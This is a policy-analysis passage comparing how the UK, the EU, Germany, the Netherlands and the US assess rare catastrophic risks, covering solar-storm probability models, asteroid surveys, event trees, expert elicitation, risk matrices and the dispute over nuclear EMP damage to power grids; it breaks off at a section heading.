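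The session opened with the lead department model. Hargreaves argued that if resilience had its own structure, other officials would stop treating it as part of their jobs. Eagle rejected a national emergency body like those in some other countries, because it would have to prepare for everything without departments' specialist knowledge. A member then raised a proposal from a representative of the country's fire chiefs for a lead agency on national resilience. Eagle replied that the Cabinet Office already had the expertise, could call in anyone else it needed, and was responsible for coordinating the work. The UK Government had already defended the model in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, arguing that duplicating departments' work at the centre would blur responsibility.

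These are good arguments for keeping most risks where they are. The energy department, for example, should lead on restoring electricity. But the arguments are weaker for a catastrophe that hits power, water, food and hospitals together, since no single department has the expertise for that either. The government has partly accepted this. Hargreaves told the committee that the Cabinet Office became a co-owner of the largest risks after the pandemic.

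Whether to put any of this into law is now an open question. A consultation on the Civil Contingencies Act ran from 14 July to 4 October 2026 and covered, among other things, whether to bring the central government's arrangements under the Act. It asked respondents to describe the effects of leaving those arrangements outside statute in no more than 250 words. The Cabinet Office promised to respond within twelve weeks of the closing date, by 27 December. Large changes seem unlikely, since the consultation document calls the existing model effective and the Cabinet Office's press notice says the Act is "thought to be fit for purpose".

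The British government published two editions of its register in eighteen months with no law requiring either, while the American departments missed deadlines that Congress had set by law. Supporters of a statutory duty have to explain this difference, but two editions are not much evidence, and both came soon after a pandemic that had embarrassed the government. A legal duty would matter most in decades when the subject gets little attention.

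### The European Union's reporting duty

EU countries must report on their disaster risks at a fixed interval, although the rules leave them a great deal of freedom. Decision 1313/2013 set up the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries help one another in disasters. Article 6 requires them to assess their risks and their ability to manage them, and to develop their disaster planning further. Every three years they must send the Commission a summary of these assessments that also covers their main prevention and preparedness measures. The EU has revised the article twice since 2013, according to a Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor.

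The European Commission's 2019 guidelines let each country decide which of its risks are "key" and withhold information that would harm its essential security interests. The guidelines include a template to make the summaries comparable, but using it is optional. The first summaries under the current rules were due on 31 December 2020, and the third round is due at the end of 2026.

The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) reviews the second round. Of the 37 countries in the mechanism, 32 reported. Most met an extended deadline of 30 June 2024, and seven reported later, the last in June 2025. Nearly a third of the 32 did not provide an adequate summary. Some sent the full national assessment instead, and others left out essential information or supplied a web link. Six countries made only minor changes to their previous reports, and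 Malta confirmed all its 2015 findings.

All 27 EU member states reported, compared with five of the ten other participants. The five countries that sent nothing were Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Ukraine was at war and Moldova had only just become a participant, so EU law may not fully explain the difference. The Commission also publishes the names of countries that don't report, which may also encourage reporting. Congress could do the same at little expense by having an outside body announce each year which assessments had arrived.

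Article 6 also highlights high-impact, low-probability risks. Twenty-eight countries named at least one, most often a nuclear accident or an earthquake. Fewer than a third of countries mentioned scenarios that combine several risks. More than a third said they used foresight methods, but the Commission found that this work seldom looked far ahead. "Extraterrestrial risks" have become less common in countries' lists of key risks since 2015.

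Countries can also submit their arrangements to peer review by experts from elsewhere in the mechanism. The Union Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Commission releases first UCPM Report on disaster risk in Europe* (2024) lists these reviews among the tools for improving national assessments.

The EU is moving towards its own assessment. In its preparedness strategy of March 2025, the Commission promised a comprehensive assessment covering many hazards across the Union. In July 2025 it also proposed replacing Decision 1313/2013 with a regulation covering both civil protection and health emergencies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to such a regulation. Until one takes effect, the Article 6 duty continues.

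### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany has the shortest statutory interval of any system described here. Section 18 of its Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance Act requires the federal government to produce a nationwide risk analysis with the states. The interior ministry has had to report the results to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, every year since 2010. The states have to take part because they are responsible for disasters in peacetime, while the federal government is responsible for protecting civilians in war.

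Most of the German reports work through one or two scenarios in depth, whereas a British register scores a long list. Past subjects include river floods, a pandemic, a winter storm, a storm surge, a nuclear accident and drought. The reports are public, so anyone, including members of the Bundestag, can follow how a disaster might unfold from week to week. But the required annual reports are in effect instalments of one long assessment, so a given hazard may not be covered for years, and readers cannot use the reports to compare all the country's risks.

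The Dutch government, by contrast, assesses a broad range of risks as a matter of policy and has research institutes score them. A network of analysts, coordinated by the national institute for public health, writes scenarios and rates each one's likelihood and the damage it would do to the country's vital interests, such as its territory, economy and public safety. The network has published its method and released broad assessments in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The Netherlands also scans for emerging risks, and is one of the few countries the Commission singles out for doing so.

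The Dutch arrangement deals with the conflict of interest in the British one, because the analysts do not run the policies whose risks they score. However, officials who had no part in an assessment may find it easier to ignore.

### How the systems compare

| System | Basis | Interval | Looks ahead | Publication | Outside challenge | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, national | Policy | Rolling; register at irregular intervals | 5 years for hazards, 2 for threats | Register public, full assessment classified | Expert panels review it | Hears an annual statement |
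| UK, local | Statute | "From time to time" | No fixed period | Where useful for handling emergencies | Ministers may impose their own assessment | No direct role |
| EU | EU law | 3 years | Each country decides | Commission publishes an overview | Commission analysis and peer review | European Parliament receives the overview |
| Germany | Statute | 1 year | No fixed period | Public | Specialists help write scenarios | Bundestag receives the results |
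| Netherlands | Policy | About 3 years | About 5 years | Public | Research institutes write it | Government sends it to parliament |
| US, global catastrophic risk | Statute | 10 years | 30 years | Optional; first report public | DHS must consult outside experts | Four committees receive the report |

The systems that revise most often tend to look the shortest distance ahead. This does little harm for solar storms, because their average chance per year barely changes from one decade to the next. It matters much more for a danger that is negligible today but could be grave in fifteen years, such as one from a technology still in development. A five-year assessment can leave out such a danger every time until it is close. The American report, with its 30-year view, would have to consider it immediately but might not return to it for ten years. A government could keep the 30-year view and revise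 it every two or three years, but none of these systems requires that.

### National emergencies and civilisation-scale events

The British method paper generally required a hazard to have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the NSRA. By common estimates, an asteroid a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, which is well below that minimum. The 2026 guide does not mention a minimum, and its lowest band covers any likelihood below 0.2%.

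A floor of this kind excludes unlikely hazards however bad they would be. A hazard with a chance just under 1 in 100,000 a year of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, would fall below it. Yet its expected toll would be nearly 690 deaths a year, more than that of many risks well above the floor. Officials could fairly argue that the NSRA is a tool for planning emergency responses, and that no response plan helps when everyone is dead. But that argument doesn't apply to prevention, or to disasters that most people would survive.

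Under other rules in the paper, officials could also set aside a risk if a more likely one had similar consequences, or if they lacked the evidence to assess it. They will often lack that evidence for unprecedented catastrophes. Congress, by contrast, required a comprehensive list that includes threats of very low likelihood.

The scoring also caps impact at five, so a disaster that Britain could recover from in a decade may score the same as one that ended the country. This is a problem for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing each risk, though not for planners who only need to know which risks are severe.

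Some British entries come close to civilisation scale. In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic, up to half the population falls ill, and the register includes a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. However, officials score such events by the harm to Britain and its interests, and leave out the worst versions. The classified assessment may go further on nuclear war, but the public cannot check this.

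Germany's scenarios and the Dutch assessments likewise concern harm to one country, and Article 6 allows EU members to do the same. A national government has good reason to begin with its own population, but if every country counts only its own losses, none has a duty to add up the losses across countries, and each will undervalue prevention that mostly benefits foreigners.

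## How is a likelihood put on an event that has hardly ever happened?

Officials estimate the likelihood of rare catastrophes in four main ways. They extrapolate from records of smaller events, model the physics or engineering of a disaster, ask experts for probabilities, or describe one severe scenario and place it in a broad band of likelihood. Each method needs something that rare catastrophes tend to lack, such as a long record or experts with proven accuracy, so the estimates can differ widely. Estimates of the chance of another solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 range from 0.33% to about 18% per decade. British officials could put such a storm in any of the four lowest of their five likelihood bands, depending on which estimate they chose.

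### Counting past events

The simplest estimate is the number of past events divided by the length of the record. One storm as large as the 1859 storm in about 167 years gives a chance of roughly 6% a decade. But a single event is weak evidence of the underlying rate. If such storms strike at random, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15% to 28% a decade.

If an event has never happened, the historical record can only put an upper limit on its likelihood. No country has attacked another with a high-altitude nuclear pulse in the 81 years since the first nuclear explosion. If the chance of an attack had been 3.7% every year, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so the yearly chance is probably lower than 3.7%. This limit is of little use to a planner because it allows for anything from an attack every 27 years on average to none ever. The calculation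 also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is hard to believe of nuclear attack.

### Extrapolating from smaller solar storms

Researchers have more data on solar storms, because small ones are common. They usually measure a storm by the Dst index, the average disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas (nT). Observatories have recorded it every hour since 1957. Storms push the index below zero, but the figures here leave out the minus sign, so a larger number means a stronger storm. On quiet days the index stays within about 20 nT of zero. It reached 589 nT in March 1989, when a storm cut off power to six million people in Canada. Many researchers put the 1859 storm at about 850 nT. No storm in the hourly record comes close to that, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

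They start by listing every storm above some minimum strength and fitting a curve that gives the share of storms reaching any given strength. They then extend the curve to 850 nT and read off the share there. Multiplying that share by the number of storms in a decade gives the expected number of 1859-size storms, λ. If storms are independent of one another, the probability follows:

P(at least one in a decade) = 1 − e^(−λ)

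Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, worked through an example using the 373 geomagnetic storms above 100 nT between 1957 and 2014. Under a curve called a power law, about 0.3% of these storms reach 850 nT. That implies 1.1 such storms over the whole period, or 0.19 a decade, and a 17.6% chance of at least one in a decade. Under a more flexible curve fitted to the same storms, the share is 0.005% and the chance falls to 0.33%, less than a fiftieth of the first estimate.

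The difference is in the tail, the part of the curve that covers the strongest storms. In an exponential tail, the share of storms above a given strength halves each time that strength rises by a fixed amount. In the simplest power-law tail, the share halves each time the strength doubles. The table compares the two using invented figures.

| Strength | Share of storms at least this strong, exponential tail | Share of storms at least this strong, power-law tail |
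|---|---|---|
| 100 nT | 100% | 100% |
| 200 nT | 50% | 50% |
| 400 nT | 12.5% | 25% |
| 800 nT | 0.8% | 12.5% |

The curves agree at 200 nT, where there are many storms to check them against, but differ by a factor of sixteen at 800 nT, where there are none.

### Riley's 12% and the later estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Pete Riley of the company Predictive Science, whose 2012 paper *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* put the chance of a storm above 850 nT in the following decade at about 12%. *Wired* magazine turned this into a 1-in-8 chance of a "catastrophic solar megastorm" by 2020. According to Riley's 2014 slides of the same title, the method assumes that storms occur independently and at a roughly constant rate, and that their strengths follow a power law.

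Later researchers relaxed these assumptions. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) compares a power law with a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) uses an exponential tail and allows storms to cluster.

| Estimate | Shape of the tail | Chance in a decade | 95% interval |
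|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | Power law | 12% | None given |
| Open Philanthropy | Power law | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
| Riley and Love | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Riley and Love | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | Exponential | 0.92% | 0.46–1.88% |
| Open Philanthropy | Generalised Pareto | 0.33% | 0.0–4.0% |

The estimate depends most on the shape of the tail. The generalised Pareto in the last row comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a set of data. According to this theory, almost any tail, followed far enough, resembles a curve from a single family. The family includes power laws, exponential curves and curves that stop at a fixed maximum, so researchers can use the data to choose among them instead of assuming a power law at the start. Moriña and colleagues also tested the tail directly and found that the data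 were compatible with an exponential tail but not with a power law.

In the model of Moriña and colleagues, the chance of a new storm falls as the time since the last one grows. Their formula gives about 3% for the decade straight after an 1859-size storm but only 0.92% for 2018 to 2027, because so many quiet years have passed. This contradicts the popular idea that a big storm is "overdue", but it is a bold extrapolation. The clustering appears in much weaker storms, over a 61-year record, and may well come from the eleven-year solar cycle, in which case it is weak evidence about gaps of a century and a half.

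The exact strength of the 1859 storm is also unknown. An early estimate put it at 1,760 nT. For a storm of that strength, Riley's method gives a chance of 1.5% a decade, and the model of Moriña and colleagues gives 0.0005%. *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 964 nT with the most extreme reading from the Colaba observatory in Bombay, and 866 nT without it. Including that reading more than triples the typical wait for such a storm under the formula of Moriña and colleagues.

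Finally, researchers have to choose which data to use. Riley also estimated the risk from the speeds of solar eruptions. Using all eruptions faster than 700 kilometres a second gave an 85% chance in a decade, which he rejected as not credible. Using only those faster than 2,000 gave 12%. Parrott (2015), in *A second look at “On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events”*, a self-published critique, reasonably objects that a sound method should have worked on the larger set as well. Parrott also could not reproduce the 12% from the magnetic data, and got 16% or 27% depending on how he read the paper. But he counts the 1.5% figure as a sign of inconsistency, although it refers to a storm twice as strong.

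A short record can sometimes be extended with natural traces of earlier events. Riley tried nitrate in Greenland ice, which some physicists took for a 400-year record of solar storms. Parrott reports later work that undermined this interpretation. Only one of fourteen ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica has a nitrate spike dated to 1859, and that spike probably came from forest fires. Isotopes in tree rings and ice have proved more useful. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026), a report by the expert group that advises on Britain's scenario, treats them as further evidence that very severe radiation storms reach the Earth on a timescale of thousands of years. Radiation storms differ from the magnetic storms that threaten power grids, so this evidence does not establish the likelihood of another magnetic storm like the one in 1859.

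The lower estimates have not displaced the older ones. *Extreme solar events* (2022), a review, collected published waiting times for an 850 nT storm and found a range of 49 to 333 years. The median was 93 years, which implies a chance of about 10% a decade. Elvidge and Angling (2016), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares*, also arrived at about once a century, without the power law. But they studied flares, and a large flare does not always bring a large magnetic storm.

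Researchers disagree on whether a storm much stronger than the one in 1859 is possible. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) applies extreme value theory to the storms of 1957 to 2014 and finds a ceiling of about 851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm the worst case. The review cites a calculated limit of around 2,000 nT. A ceiling inferred from 58 years of data deserves little trust, especially because Love and colleagues have since estimated that the 1859 storm exceeded it.

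A few per cent a decade is probably the most defensible figure. The power law fits the largest recorded storms badly, which counts against the 12% estimate. But 0.33% seems too low. One such storm has happened in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, and Open Philanthropy concedes that the probability of any in that time would have been about 6.6% if the chance were 0.33% a decade.

### Why asteroids are easier

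Researchers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact much more confidently, because they can count the asteroids before one hits. About a thousand asteroids at least a kilometre across have orbits that come near the Earth's. Each has, on average, roughly a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. Multiplying these two numbers gives about one impact every half a million years, an estimate that researchers can check independently using craters on the Moon.

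Surveys also change the estimate for the near future. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate its path for decades ahead and usually rule out a collision. They have found roughly 95% of the kilometre-sized asteroids, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Most of the remaining risk from this group comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance of an impact is nearer one in ten million a year. The method works less well for comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning, and for smaller asteroids, because astronomers have found fewer than half of those above 140 metres.

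Firm probability estimates let governments agree in advance when to act. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), an international group of space agencies would start assessing missions against an object larger than 50 metres if its chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years rose above 1%. A similar trigger for solar storms would be hard to apply because the estimates in the table above fall on both sides of almost any threshold.

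Most other catastrophes have no equivalent of an asteroid survey. In the first American assessment of global catastrophic risk, RAND (2024) covered six threats and hazards, including asteroids, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and estimated their likelihood only "where feasible".

### Physical models and event trees

A physical model calculates an event's effects from physical laws, so it can cover cases that nobody has seen. NASA (2025) describes one for asteroids. Its analysts simulate millions of impacts, varying the asteroid's density, strength, speed, entry angle and impact location. For each case, the model calculates how the asteroid breaks up in the atmosphere and how far the blast and other effects reach. The analysts use the share of cases that cause a given level of damage as the probability of that damage if the asteroid hits.

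Modellers need a similar calculation for power grids, because Dst is a planetary average and a grid responds to how fast the field changes nearby. They combine this rate of change with the conductivity of the ground and the resistance of the power lines to find the current through each transformer. Hapgood and colleagues suggest a worst case of a 5,000 nT change in one minute, which is a tenth of the total strength of the magnetic field in Britain. The Dst record also can't show where in a country the currents were largest. Hapgood and colleagues report that in the 1989 storm, the largest currents in Britain were probably at the eastern and western edges of southern England and Wales, not in the north, where the aurora is more common.

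Such models need checking against measurements, which are scarce. One of the papers behind the 5,000 nT figure extrapolates from a single measurement on a Swedish railway circuit in 1921. Grid operators in Great Britain have four monitors for these currents and plan to install more than 100, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026). Better modelling can raise or lower the estimate. The report describes early findings that parts of the electricity system are less at risk from space weather than officials had thought, while the system is becoming more vulnerable to failures in telecoms and data services.

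Where a disaster requires several things to go wrong in turn, engineers draw an event tree. They begin with a triggering event, branch at each point where a safeguard could work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe solar storm has a 1% chance of happening each year. Operators fail to protect the grid in time in 20% of such storms, many transformers burn out in 10% of those cases, and spares run short in 30% of those. The chance of a long blackout is:

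0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00006 a year, or about once in 17,000 years

An event tree is useful because engineers often have evidence about the separate steps even when the whole sequence has never occurred. They know, for instance, that replacing a transformer takes one to two months if the country has a spare and much longer if somebody has to build one. The tree also shows which safeguards would be most useful to improve.

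Treating the steps as more independent than they are can make the estimate too low. A storm too strong for the operators to manage is also more likely to burn out many transformers, which would use up the spares. If the last two probabilities are 50% each, the blackout comes once in 2,000 years, more than eight times as often. A tree also leaves out any path its designers did not think of. This is a serious weakness for solar storms, because Hapgood and colleagues consider it highly likely that failures in different systems would interact in ways that are "fundamentally difficult to predict".

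### Asking experts

When assessors can't get a probability from records or models, they can ask experts to estimate one. In a well-run elicitation, the organisers first define the event precisely, so that everyone estimates the same thing. Each expert then gives an estimate, usually with a range, in private so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. In the Delphi method, the experts then see one another's answers and reasons and estimate again.

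*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used a version of this method. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one model of a cyberattack, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated them again. They disagreed especially widely about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each would attempt an attack. They also differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. This makes their answers harder to combine, because a narrow range from one expert may reflect temperament more than knowledge.

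How organisers combine the estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 4.2%, almost entirely because of the fifth expert. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common compromise, gives 0.3%. Using the median discards anything the fifth expert knows that the others don't, but the mean is badly misleading if that expert is wrong. Some organisers therefore give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This works best when the test questions resemble the real one, which is hard to arrange for an event with no precedent.

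The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to apply such methods to the end of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants included 80 experts, mostly on particular risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They first made estimates alone, then worked in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers could not score the long-range answers until 2100, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would estimate.

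| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: at least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 6% | 1% |

The groups moved only slightly closer after months of argument with money at stake, and they differed most over AI. The organisers had hoped that persuasion would narrow the gap. The fact that it persisted suggests that people began from different views about how the world works, and were not simply missing one another's evidence.

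In 2025 the organisers scored the questions whose answers were by then known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The organisers found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and a person's estimate of the long-term risk, so there is no easy way to decide which group to believe about extinction. The scores do show that people with a good general forecasting record can still make large errors about a fast-moving technology.

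### The reasonable worst case

The British government estimates the likelihood of a specific scenario, not of a hazard in general. The Met Office, the national weather service, describes the scenario for severe space weather as one to two weeks of extreme solar activity with several kinds of eruption, at least one about as strong as the 1859 storm. In 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5–25%.

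The likelihood depends on how severe officials make the scenario, since worse versions of any hazard are rarer. A planner who sees only one storm scenario learns nothing about milder, more likely storms or about storms beyond the cut-off. This is manageable as long as everyone remembers that the scenario is a planning tool. The National Audit Office notes that past reviews of the system warned the government not to treat a scenario as a prediction and to consider a range of ways each risk could unfold. The government includes extra scenarios for some risks, such as separate ones for coastal, river and surface-water flooding.

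Attacks need a different procedure because attackers choose when to act. For the 2023 register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials weighed an attacker's intent and capability against the vulnerability of the target and turned these judgements into one percentage, so that they could plot attacks and accidents on the same chart. But the percentage for a flood may rest on decades of river levels, while the one for an attack is largely the judgement of intelligence analysts. Officials therefore gave each score a confidence rating and drew lines on the chart to show the uncertainty.

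### The bands and what they hide

The chart is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, each scored from 1 to 5. The 2026 register's likelihood bands, shown below, cover the next five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, and the next two years for malicious ones. The yearly figures assume a constant chance within each period.

| Score | Chance over the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious | Yearly chance, malicious |
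|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The same score therefore means a yearly chance about two and a half times as high for an attack as for an accident. An accident with a 1.5% chance each year has a 7.3% chance over five years and scores 4. An attack with the same yearly chance has a 3.0% chance over two years and scores 3, so comparing the scores directly makes the attack look less likely than the accident.

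The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. It covers every natural hazard with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring in five years, which is equivalent to one event in 2,500 years, and gives them all the same score. An event expected once in 3,000 years shares the band with the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, which is more than 150 times rarer. According to Hapgood and colleagues, the British assessment has dropped its old minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, so officials can now consider the rarest catastrophes.

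The score for a solar storm can depend heavily on the choice of model. Riley's estimate of 12% a decade is equivalent to 6.2% over five years, which scores 4. The lognormal estimate by Riley and Love scores 3, the one by Moriña and colleagues scores 2, and Open Philanthropy's 0.33% scores 1. Even a small disagreement can change the score near the edge of a band. A storm expected once in 93 years has a 5.2% chance over five years and scores 4, while one expected once in 100 years has a 4.9% chance and scores 3. The official range of 5–25% is consistent with the median in the published literature, but a reader who sees only the score of 4 cannot tell that other respectable methods would give 1, 2 or 3.

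### Cox's criticism

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the classic case against this kind of chart in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. He also found that when more severe events tend to be rarer, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because its rankings may be less accurate than random ones.

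Scoring likelihood and impact in bands can rank a rare catastrophe below a much smaller risk. For example, if one hazard has a 0.1% chance over five years of killing ten million people and another has a 6% chance of killing 500, the expected deaths are 10,000 and 30. If 500 deaths count as an impact of 4, the first hazard scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the second scores 4 for both. Multiplying the scores ranks the second hazard higher, by 16 to 5. Adding them suits the British chart better, because its scales are logarithmic and each likelihood band starts roughly five times higher than the one below, but the second hazard still ranks higher, by 8 to 6.

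The government does not publish a single combined score, and it claims less for the matrix than Cox's criticism assumes. The Cabinet Office describes the matrix as a way to compare risks on one scale and help people visualise them. The assessment lists a representative set of risks rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of power or water. A planner deciding whether to prepare for a long power cut does not need to know whether its cause occurs once in 3,000 years or once in 30,000.

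The defence is weaker when government is deciding what to spend on prevention. The National Audit Office reports that in the 2025 Spending Review the Cabinet Office asked departments for the first time which of their bids would improve resilience to the risks in the national assessment, and used the answers to advise the Treasury on priorities. If likelihood and impact scores guide that advice, Cox's objection applies in full, and the officials would need the underlying estimates as well as the bands.

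## What do assessors do when they know their models are weak?

Assessors who distrust their models can publish a range, list what they could not assess, commission research, prepare for damage common to many disasters, or choose measures that work tolerably well whichever model is right. Governments have relied most on research. For more than twenty years, American experts have studied what a nuclear EMP would do to the power grid, and they still disagree about whether it would black out one region or leave much of the country without power for months. Both sides recommend some of the same inexpensive protections, so the government could adopt those before the dispute is settled.

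### Data, models and adversaries

An estimate may be weak because measurements are scarce. For example, engineers may not know what voltage destroys a protective relay, a device that detects a fault on a power line and disconnects the line before the fault damages other equipment. They can find out by testing more relays.

Better measurements help less when experts disagree about the model itself. For example, Open Philanthropy's two estimates for a solar storm like the one in 1859 came from different curves fitted to the same data, and it might take another enormous storm to show which curve is right. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it.

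An adversary's choices are harder still to estimate. The damage from an EMP attack depends on how many weapons the enemy uses and how high they explode, and laboratory tests can't measure these choices, which the enemy has not yet made. Attackers also adapt to defences, so assessors need to test a defence against the attacks it leaves open as well as the one they think is most likely.

### Ranges, ratings and gaps

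Giving a range is the simplest way to express uncertainty, but the range usually covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the model were right. The 95% intervals around Open Philanthropy's two storm estimates do not overlap. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell how much the answer depended on the choice of curve.

The confidence ratings in the British assessment can reflect doubt about the model as well as the data. But they are easy to ignore, because a score of 4 appears in the same square of the chart whether officials are sure of it or guessing.

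Assessors can also say what they left out, as Congress requires in the law on global catastrophic risk, but readers may then treat the omitted risk as zero. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adopted a rule to prevent this. In *EMP/GMD Phase 0 Report*, Rivera, Backhaus and colleagues (2016) planned to sort possible electromagnetic pulses and solar storms into events of "concern" and "no-concern", and to study only the events of concern in detail. They would lean towards "concern" wherever the evidence was uncertain or experts disagreed significantly. This seems right for a first screening, because poorly understood events get further study. It would work badly for allocating money, because almost every rare catastrophe would qualify.

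### What can be quantified about nuclear war

Assessors have little evidence on which to base a probability for some risks, such as nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, and no terrorist group has ever set one off. False alarms add some evidence, but how close any of them came to starting a war is a matter of judgement. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine how analysts assess the risk of nuclear war. Their report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods and gives no probability of its own.

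Physicists can calculate the blast from a given weapon over a given city fairly well. The National Academies committee found that experts understand other physical effects less well, including fires, damage to modern cities, electromagnetic pulse and changes in the climate. They know even less about how societies and governments would react.

A second study for Congress, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), works through the climate effects one step at a time. Explosions start fires, the fires produce soot, and some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight and cools the ground. Crops then fail and people go hungry. An error at any step affects every later step. The amount of soot depends on how much of a city would burn. If the smoke stays low, rain soon washes it out.

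Modellers had already disagreed about how much a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the climate. Robock and colleagues (2007) predicted years of global cooling, but Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, calculated that too little soot would rise high enough to have much effect. The 2025 committee recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare the results. This could show which step causes the disagreement, and therefore what researchers should measure next, though it would not show how likely a war is.

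### The EMP Commission's findings

The dispute over EMP is a good test of how much research can settle. A nuclear pulse has several parts that do different kinds of damage. The early pulse, called E1, lasts about a microsecond and sends surges through cables into electronics. An intermediate pulse resembles lightning, which grids are already protected against. The late pulse, E3, arises as the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Like a solar storm, it drives currents along power lines into transformers, which may overheat. The transformers also absorb more reactive power, which a grid needs to maintain its voltage. If the voltage collapses, a whole region can lose electricity even though little equipment is broken.

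The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) presents the pessimistic case. Congress had asked the nine commissioners to assess the danger, and they concluded that one attack could shut down a large part of the grid almost instantly. Parts of it might stay down for months, or for a year or more, because some essential equipment is no longer made in the United States and ordinarily takes up to a year to obtain. Many people might eventually die for lack of basic necessities. The commissioners also thought the country could manage the problem at a feasible cost.

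The commissioners found that few people had tested modern electronics against a pulse, so they paid for some tests. They put common industrial control systems in a government simulator, and every system failed in some way. A device might suffer physical damage at one port and none at another, and some control units reported false readings. The simulator did not reproduce every feature of a real pulse, so the commissioners had to use analysis and judgement to infer the collapse of a grid from these failures.

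In Rivera and colleagues' reconstruction, the commissioners reasoned that the heavy equipment was fairly robust but the electronics that controlled it were not. A power station that lost its controls might shut down improperly and wreck its machinery. The commissioners then asked how important each vulnerable component was and how hard it would be to restore, and recommended protecting or duplicating the ones that mattered most.

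In its last round of work, the commission called EMP an "existential" issue (*Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP*, 2018). It also analysed two Soviet nuclear tests from 1962 and recommended that engineers test equipment against a late pulse of 85 volts per kilometre.

### What EPRI modelled and found

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a research non-profit whose members generate about 90% of the electricity in the United States, according to its *Written Testimony* to the Senate. It began its own research in 2016, when some people wanted utilities to adopt the protection that the armed forces use. EPRI (2019) describes the resulting three-year study of the transmission system, which used attack scenarios from Los Alamos.

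The researchers modelled the surges that an early pulse would send into relays, then tested in a laboratory what relays could withstand. They exposed some directly to simulated pulses and injected surges into the cables of others. They then compared the modelled surges with the test results to estimate how many relays would fail. At a field strength of 25 kilovolts per metre, about 5% of the places where transmission lines end could have a damaged or disrupted relay. At 50 kilovolts per metre, the figure rose to about 15%.

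For the late pulse, EPRI simulated a single explosion over each of eleven notional targets to see whether the grid's voltage would collapse. It concluded that a blackout across several states was possible but that immediate, widespread damage to transformers was unlikely. In *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI Journal's summary of the study, Randy Horton, who oversaw the research, said the findings did not support the belief in nationwide blackouts lasting for years. He also warned readers not to conclude that EPRI had "solved the HEMP problem" (HEMP is high-altitude EMP), since a pulse would hit everything and his team had studied only transmission.

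### Why the two disagree

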